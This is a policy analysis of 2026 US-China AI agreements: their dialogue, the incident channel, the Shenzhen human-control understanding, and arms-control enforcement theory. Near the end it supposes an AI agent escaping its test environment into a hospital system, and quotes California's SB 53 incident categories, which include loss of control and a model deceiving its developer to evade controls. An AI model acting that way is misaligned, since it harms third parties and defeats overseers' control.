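# US-China agreements on AI risk: what talks, an incident hotline and verification can enforce

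## What makes a promise between states enforceable

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The agreement raises the question of whether a promise between rival governments can hold when one would gain by breaking it.

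The White House and the Chinese State Council announced the deal in separate texts that nearly match, apart from their name for AI. The White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's new name for it, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had accepted the term. The State Council's text, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout, as does the dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments promise another exchange of views in November 2026 (the White House wrote "by November") and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither text's passage on AI defines an incident, limits what either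 country may build or names a penalty.

### Dialogues, hotlines, notification duties and verified limits

Governments use the word "agreement" for arrangements with very different obligations. A dialogue obliges two sides to meet, and about the only way to break that promise is not to attend. A hotline is a standing, direct line between two governments for use in a crisis, but neither has to send a message or answer one. A notification duty goes further by requiring a state to tell another state about a defined kind of event within a set time. The agreement therefore has to specify which events count (the trigger) and how long the state has, and a state that fails to report such an event is in breach. A verified limit restricts conduct itself, such as the number of missiles a state deploys or the computing power it uses to train one AI system, and gives the other side a way to check compliance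 without relying on that state's word.

*Arms Control Agreements*, an online list from the Federation of American Scientists, separates US bilateral accords in roughly this way. It puts the strategic arms treaties with Moscow in one group, and the Hot Line agreements, the Incidents at Sea agreements and the accord on notifying missile launches in another, labelled "risk reduction".

These arrangements need different amounts of enforcement. If both governments mainly want to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding, neither gains by staying off the hotline, so it needs no penalties. A duty to notify is harder to rely on, because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing or revealing accident. A limit on something valuable is the hardest to rely on, because a violator gets the very thing the limit restrains. For now, the AI incident channel is closer to a hotline than to a duty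 to notify. Berkowitz noted that it was not clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main body of rules on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains that US lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements that the president ratifies with the advice and consent of the Senate. Presidents conclude other international agreements as executive agreements, mostly with authorization from Congress but sometimes on their own authority. Both kinds are equally binding under international law.

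A political commitment, such as a line in a summit statement, is a promise that is not binding under international law. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, calls formal arms control accords legally binding and informal ones politically binding. It adds that a party to a formal accord may have remedies under international law when another party breaches it. In September 2026 the two governments published parallel announcements of a summit's results, which look like a political commitment.

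Legal remedies for breaking a treaty are limited. International tribunals can settle a dispute over a treaty if the parties consent, but Chayes and Chayes observe that compulsory settlement is not generally available. If a great power consented to a case at the International Court of Justice and lost, the winner would have to turn to the Security Council for enforcement under the UN Charter, and the United States and China each hold a veto there. A government can also leave a treaty lawfully. The United States did so in 2002, using the withdrawal clause of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defenses.

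Legal form still matters, according to Chayes and Chayes, because states react more harshly when a binding agreement is breached. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defense system with no ABM Treaty in force, Washington would have answered with its own system or some other suitable move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have brought a hostile reaction across the board and damaged relations for a long time. Governments can also restrain themselves without a treaty. In September and October 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons that no treaty required.

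### Four tests

Whether a promise between states can hold depends mostly on the answers to four questions, since its legal form does not settle the matter.

1. Is the promise precise? The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it is hard to pass off such a test as anything else.
2. Can the other side see a breach in time? Between the world wars the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of warships.
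3. Does a breach cost the violator more than it gains? Port authorities can detain an oil tanker that lacks its pollution certificate, which costs the operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance with the equipment rules is almost perfect.
4. Does the arrangement survive a crisis? New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review by a former US official, finds that Moscow's compliance worsened once its relationship with Washington became more adversarial in the 2000s.

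The naval and tanker cases come from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

A treaty's precision is better judged by whether both parties would recognize the same act as a breach than by its length. The test ban has five articles on two or three pages, while the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is the size of a telephone book, and Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates loopholes, as it does in a tax code. The ABM Treaty allowed certain radars only "on the periphery" of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometers from the border. It was debatable whether this counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier lack of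 a US reaction had contributed to the choice of site.

Whether a state can detect another's breach depends on what it can observe from outside. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defense without breaking the ABM Treaty, and a legal unit in the Pentagon checked every planned test against a set of classified internal rules. Items usually passed because of power limits or other design features that the testers knew about but an outsider could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes accept that the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A limit on AI training would face the same problem, which is why most proposals for verifying one start with the computing power involved.

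### When a promise enforces itself

Without a court, only the other party can enforce a promise, by ceasing to keep its own side of the bargain. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai writes that a simple model of this situation, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped the study of international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the model, two parties repeatedly choose between restraint and breach. In any single round, each does better by breaching, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both show restraint than if both breach. The prospect of later rounds can keep them from breaching.

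The condition for that takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let T be what a state earns in each period while it cheats unseen, R what it earns under mutual restraint, and P what it earns once both have abandoned the deal, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. A state that keeps its promise forever collects R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A state that cheats collects T for the k periods before the other side finds out, and P in every period after that. Its total is

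[T(1−d^k) + P·d^k] / (1−d).

Restraint pays if R/(1−d) is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The right-hand side is the extra gain from undetected cheating (T − R) divided by the difference in payoff between successful cheating and a collapsed agreement (T − P). The left-hand side shrinks as detection slows. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and d=0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, and honest behavior is worth 30 in total.

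| Periods before discovery (k) | d^k | Total from cheating | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | no |

So the promise holds if the other side discovers cheating within six periods, but not if discovery takes seven. That limit falls to two periods if cheating earns 9 per period instead of 5. It falls to three if cheating still earns 5 but the government cares less about the future, with d at 0.8.

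The numbers are invented, and the condition rests on assumptions that real governments may not meet. One is that punishment immediately follows discovery. If it doesn't, k has to cover the time it takes to react as well as the time it takes to find out, and reaction can be the slower part. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that domestic politics in the United States inhibited a response even to naval violations that American officials knew about. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish US defense think tank, argues more generally that Washington values the arms control process so highly that it is slow to call out breaches and keeps honoring agreements the other side has broken. It also endorses the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control must fail between hostile states, but slow reactions alone are not enough to support that claim.

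In the model, cheating is also always detected and there are no false alarms, but a false alarm followed by permanent retaliation would destroy a good agreement. The model represents each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies build most advanced AI. A government could therefore break a promise by failing to supervise a firm, and the other side could not easily tell this from deliberate cheating. The length of a period is not fixed either. Where AI capabilities change within months, yearly inspections could leave several periods in which a state could profit from cheating undetected.

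The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that the violator falls back to P once the other side catches it. If cheating instead leaves it with a lasting lead, worth L in every later period, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−L). If L is 2, the other side has to discover the cheating within three periods instead of six. If L is 3, the same payoff as mutual restraint, the right-hand side equals 1 and detection can never be fast enough, because even a violator caught after one period comes out ahead.

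Whether a lead in AI would last like that is an open question. It might, because a more capable system could speed up work on its successor and so extend the lead, but competitors also copy each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel in the autumn of 2026 that the United States had the advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If China can catch up, L is not far above P. Fear of AI can also help a promise hold, because P would drop if both governments came to see an unrestrained race as disastrous. With P at −5 in the example above, the promise would hold through up to fifteen periods of undetected cheating.

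### Why high compliance may prove little

States appear to keep most of their agreements, and scholars disagree about why. According to *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998), realist theories, in which states keep their word only while it suits them, pushed the study of compliance to the margins after the Second World War. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had both held senior posts in the US government, helped revive it with what became known as the managerial view.

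Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally tend to comply with treaties. Reassessing a treaty every week takes a lot of time and effort, so officials follow the existing rule, and anyone inside a ministry who argues for open violation has a hard time persuading colleagues. The treaty also reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it, often over years, and officials feel obliged to obey the law. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is more often ambiguous text, the time needed to make changes, or a government's inability to do what it promised than willful defiance. A government that promises to cut sulfur dioxide by 30 percent has to change the behavior of power stations and drivers, and may not manage it. They therefore favor clearer rules, dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about who is doing what. Sanctions come far down their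 list because they are costly and can set off rounds of retaliation.

Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with their agreements but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that the agreements required little.

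An agreement's depth is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In one model of a tariff treaty, with a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5 percent cut in tariffs. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The seven-period failure in the example above also happens because the gain from cheating has outgrown the penalty.

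The paper has strong historical evidence on the early arms accords. The first strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second allowed their total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so neither side had much reason to cheat. The evidence from trade is consistent with this, since governments that wanted deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s also gave the new World Trade Organization more automatic penalties.

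Later arms treaties are harder for the argument to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and START cut warheads by about 40 percent, yet neither had formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system they would be measured against no longer existed. That reply fits START better than the 1987 treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, though Gorbachev's policies were already changing by then. A simpler answer is that enforcement can also be informal. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment helped some US-Soviet accords hold without formal provisions.

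Downs and colleagues mostly admit the limits of their evidence. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and they offer their cases of cheating as counterexamples, not as a representative sample. Chayes and Chayes concede that no one can verify the general level of compliance, and that they assume a propensity to comply because the assumption is useful. The two accounts also fit different promises. A duty to report AI accidents could easily fail in the way the managerial view describes, because its trigger was vague or a company never told its own government. A cap on the most capable systems is closer to the deep treaties that worry Downs and colleagues. If American and Chinese officials hold their AI talks on schedule for years, that record will be weak evidence that either government would keep such a cap, since meeting requires them to give up almost nothing.

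## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have not yet kept AI talks on schedule for long. Their governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again until September 2026, in New York. Beijing had signaled within months of Geneva that a second round would follow. The pace picked up in 2026, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November. The two governments published very little text after these meetings, and their most far-reaching promise, to involve humans in major military decisions, is not in any written statement.

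### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and their governments recognized a need for formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. They held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", China Daily reported. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the talks' outcomes as "modest".

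One reason the talks produced little may be that the two governments sent different kinds of people. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China's science ministry and its internet and industry regulators also took part, in supporting roles. But Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue mainly as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks. This affects how far either side can rely on the talks, because a government that values a meeting as a sign of good relations has most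 of what it wants once the meeting takes place, and it can call off the next one to show displeasure.

The second round of talks did not take place under Biden. In late August 2024 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and the Chinese press release afterwards pointed to another AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). Neither government seems to have faced any consequences when it did not happen.

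Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, that November and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention software that sorts warning data or ranks targets, though such software could shape what a leader believes when making that decision. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. It sees possible benefits in using AI there and wants the two sides to look for red lines that both can accept. Lima is what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement. Few leaders would want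 to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, so the promise probably changed nobody's plans.

According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post of its American co-leader survived the change of administration in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. That person found the team's view "far more laissez-faire" and recalled that the team "didn't seem particularly interested".

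### How trade negotiators took over the talks

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose capabilities alarmed officials in both capitals. Officials told a newspaper that this alarm prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. The visit's written outcome on AI was an answer that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, gave a reporter on 19 May. He said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he gave no date or agenda.

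The dialogue went to the officials who were already negotiating over tariffs. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai called this a practical choice because the trade teams had a relatively frequent and stable channel, and predicted that the AI talks would lean toward trade matters such as export controls. Another advantage is that a government that breaks a promise on AI could lose something it wants on tariffs. But trade disputes can then disrupt the AI talks, and either side can give up a safety commitment in exchange for a commercial one.

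Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Washington feared a future Chinese model on the level of Mythos that could carry out cyberattacks, and it wanted to discuss the alleged Chinese "distillation" of American models (training one model on the outputs of another).

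Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. The officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua's account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. On 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. He said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus", including on tariff reductions, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of existing trade arrangements, but he mentioned no agreement on AI.

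### The September texts side by side

The White House and the State Council published separate texts on AI at the end of that week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
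| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The difference in dates is small. An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese, and a December meeting would fit neither.

The difference in names could matter more. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and in that sense the two passages cover the same systems. But many people in the industry use the word for something far beyond current AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", VOA reported. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident caused by an ordinary AI system could claim that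 the channel covers only "SI". Chinese officials could not base such a claim on the Chinese text.

The passages lack even the shared definition of a frontier model that Triolo had expected. The summit brought "no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the resulting working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

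### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Sharing test methods would be the first agenda item with some technical content, but it would not oblige either government to act on the results.

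Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Within one interview he put it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records:

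- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These would be different rules. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would breach the first. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had in mind. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that both governments would also have to settle which operations count as major.

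China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was a proposal by Xi, and it does not mention armed forces. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any other written statement after the talks.

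The leaders did put other things in writing. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times (2026) reported. Six days later China and the Netherlands published a statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. So Beijing does not generally object to signing text on the subject. The public record is consistent with two explanations. The presidents may have agreed only on a broad sentiment, which Bessent then stated more sharply on television, or China may have accepted the substance but not wanted to publish it.

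### Why neither side could check it

Even a carefully drafted version of the Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a launch ordered by a human looks the same from outside as one ordered by a program. The evidence is in software, command procedures and logs, which armed forces guard closely because an enemy who understood them could disrupt them. A government could also edit the logs before sharing them.

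Even inspectors with full access would have trouble judging how much control a person had over a decision. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved", but may approve everything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an adversary can, which gives them a reason to shorten the time people have to review those decisions. The American armed forces would have the same reason if they faced a faster opponent.

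In the repeated-game model, a promise grows weaker the longer a breach goes undiscovered. If a breach would never be discovered, the promise can hold only if cheating brings no gain. Cheating may well bring no gain in peacetime when the decision is whether to start a large war, because generals and presidents have their own reasons to make that decision themselves. This is much less likely for air defense or drone combat, where the faster side may win, and least likely once fighting has started.

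### Whether the dialogue met in November

The September texts promised another exchange in November, and officials apparently did not count the Shenzhen summit as that exchange. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had formally confirmed a dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade consultation mechanism, with several rounds of contact over the agenda and participants. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month and argued that it should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

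It remains unconfirmed whether the two teams then met, and one newspaper is weak evidence even for the date. In the trade talks, an agricultural working group under the new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry could publish the date and participants of an AI session just as easily.

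The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News Xi planned to come. According to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026), sources described the summit months earlier as a backdrop for a meeting between the two, and the US had cut down the G20's own agenda. The known business for Miami is mostly commercial. The two leaders still have to finish tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so AI will have to compete with trade for their time.

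### What each government wants from the talks

Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. Yet at his news conference on 20 November he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and added that "whoever wins SI wins". These positions are consistent if the safeguards bind no other country and don't reduce the American lead. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that he sees US policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. Bessent made a similar point on CNBC, arguing that the lead of American companies was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

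In public, Xi stresses human control and the danger of misuse. In Washington he told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". His government also wants a wider forum. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, Guo said that China upholds the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Because Washington rejects global rules, the bilateral dialogue is one of the few settings that both governments accept.

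Neither government has accepted the case for slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing the most advanced work. He argued that this would require cooperation with China, but also warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. Chinese officials and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to favor the United States. Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The tone has since softened. Fear of an unrestrained race is one of the few things that could lead both governments to keep to a limit on AI without outside enforcement, but these reactions suggest that the fear is not yet strong enough.

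Chinese officials also object that American conduct undercuts the talks. The United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Shortly before that, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. The United States answers that export controls and risk talks serve different purposes. Still, a government that expects its rival to do everything it can to stay ahead has less reason to disclose its own failures.

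Even advocates of cooperation on the Chinese side mostly ask for modest things. An expert named Teng told China Daily in June that cooperation could cover only shared risks, such as AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups, and compared this with Washington and Moscow reducing nuclear risks while they competed. "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection," he said. American experts are at least as cautious. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that a long-running expert dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Supporters of this limited cooperation disagree mainly about whether small arrangements make it easier to agree on real limits later.

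### What unofficial dialogues have contributed

Experts kept talking while the governments did not. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that think tanks and universities run an informal network of "Track Two" dialogues between people who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have led one on AI in national security for seven years, including the whole gap between Geneva and New York. In October 2025, seven months before the governments agreed to resume talks, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), a private American group, published a written consensus from its digital economy dialogue. Both delegations recognized that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone.

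Some of the experts' proposals resemble what officials later took up. In the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposes exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Bessent's November speech, given at a National Committee dinner, covered both the exchange of testing practices and the incident channel. The speech shows how close officials and these experts are, but not who persuaded whom. Alarm over Mythos had also led officials to an emergency channel.

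The proposals governments have not adopted concern the structure of the talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body modeled on the two countries' military talks on maritime safety. They think such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in attending. The September texts scheduled one more meeting but set no timetable after it. Xiao (2026), writing from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

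### The talks against the four tests

The promise to meet again in November is precise enough for both governments to know at once if the other fails to appear. But the second round did not take place between 2024 and 2026, and neither side lost much by it. A future cancellation would also have little consequence, unless the trade negotiators made something else depend on the meeting.

The Lima statement clearly covers letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could inspect the other's command system to verify compliance, and a breach might be discovered only after a launch, if at all. Compliance therefore depends on each leader's own wish to keep control. That wish is probably a strong reason to comply, but it would exist without the statement.

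The Shenzhen understanding fails the test of precision, because Bessent alone described it in three incompatible ways, and the test of detection, for the reasons already given. A government would also face no penalty for an undetected breach. War would strengthen the incentive to break the understanding, because faster decisions would be most valuable just when each government cared least about its reputation for keeping promises.

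The talks have a mixed record of surviving disruption. The Geneva channel did not outlast an ordinary change of government in Washington. The 2026 talks have so far continued through new chip restrictions and a spying scandal around Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but these strains are far milder than a military crisis. Trump tied the good relationship to the two leaders personally, telling Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade truce's expiry in January 2027 could threaten the talks before either leader leaves office, because the officials who would have to fight over tariffs also run the AI dialogue.

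## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

The trade officials who run the AI talks also have to build the channel that their presidents promised in September 2026. The White House text has one sentence on it, which states that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It sets no date and leaves the two governments to work out how the channel would operate.

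### What the September sentence leaves open

Besides leaving "incident" undefined, the governments have not published a deadline or a list of what a message must contain. They have not named the offices that would send and answer messages, or said what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an incident means "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Police, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators would probably each handle a different one of these.

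The American proposal had been more specific. On 20 September, before the summit, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The published sentence refers instead to a "communication channel" and covers any incident, which suggests a hotline rather than a duty to notify. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent himself had presented the proposal as a line of communication and nothing like a treaty, so the change in wording does not show that China watered it down.

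Some Chinese commentators want more than the two governments have announced. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in early October that the two sides should settle which events to report, how fast, what information to share and how to deal with a failure to report. It added that the mechanism should not rest on verbal promises, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Such terms would create a duty to report incidents, with consequences for failing to do so. A state-linked account can suggest this without committing Beijing to it, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign.

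Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a repost of a commentator's article, claims that the two sides disagree over who decides whether an event seriously threatens national security, and over whether one government may set the threshold alone. It also claims that China had not clearly named anyone to take American calls. The article is not an official account, but such a disagreement would be unsurprising.

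### What officials have added since

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he meant incidents involving the sender's own models. Starting with these incidents is sensible, because the government with authority over a developer can usually find out what happened sooner than anyone abroad.

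The channel also leaves gaps. Chinese companies publish many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal group used one on rented servers in a third country to attack an American bank, Beijing would probably know nothing about it and could not switch the model off. It is unclear whether such a model would still count as China's.

Chinese officials have not publicly repeated Bessent's description. Xi's remarks on AI risks in Shenzhen, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are consistent with having a channel but do not describe its design. Trump said there that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem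 hovořil*.

By early December 2026 neither government had announced that the channel was open. One could be operating without an announcement, and Bessent and He Lifeng can already reach each other through the trade talks. But the two governments appear to lack an office staffed around the clock and a rule for when to call it.

### From the developer to its own government

An alert through the channel would usually start inside a company. Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Overnight the agent gets out of its test environment and enters a Shanghai hospital's appointment system. The developer might notice within minutes if it monitors the agent live, or weeks later if it reads the logs only after the tests end. Live monitoring costs money and slows the work, but later steps in the alert process cannot make up for slow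 detection. The hospital might also notice first, and then Beijing would open the exchange with a question.

The company then has to tell its own government. Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Several reporting laws already exist, but legislators wrote them for other purposes.

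California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four cases:

- Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law reserves that term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
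- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

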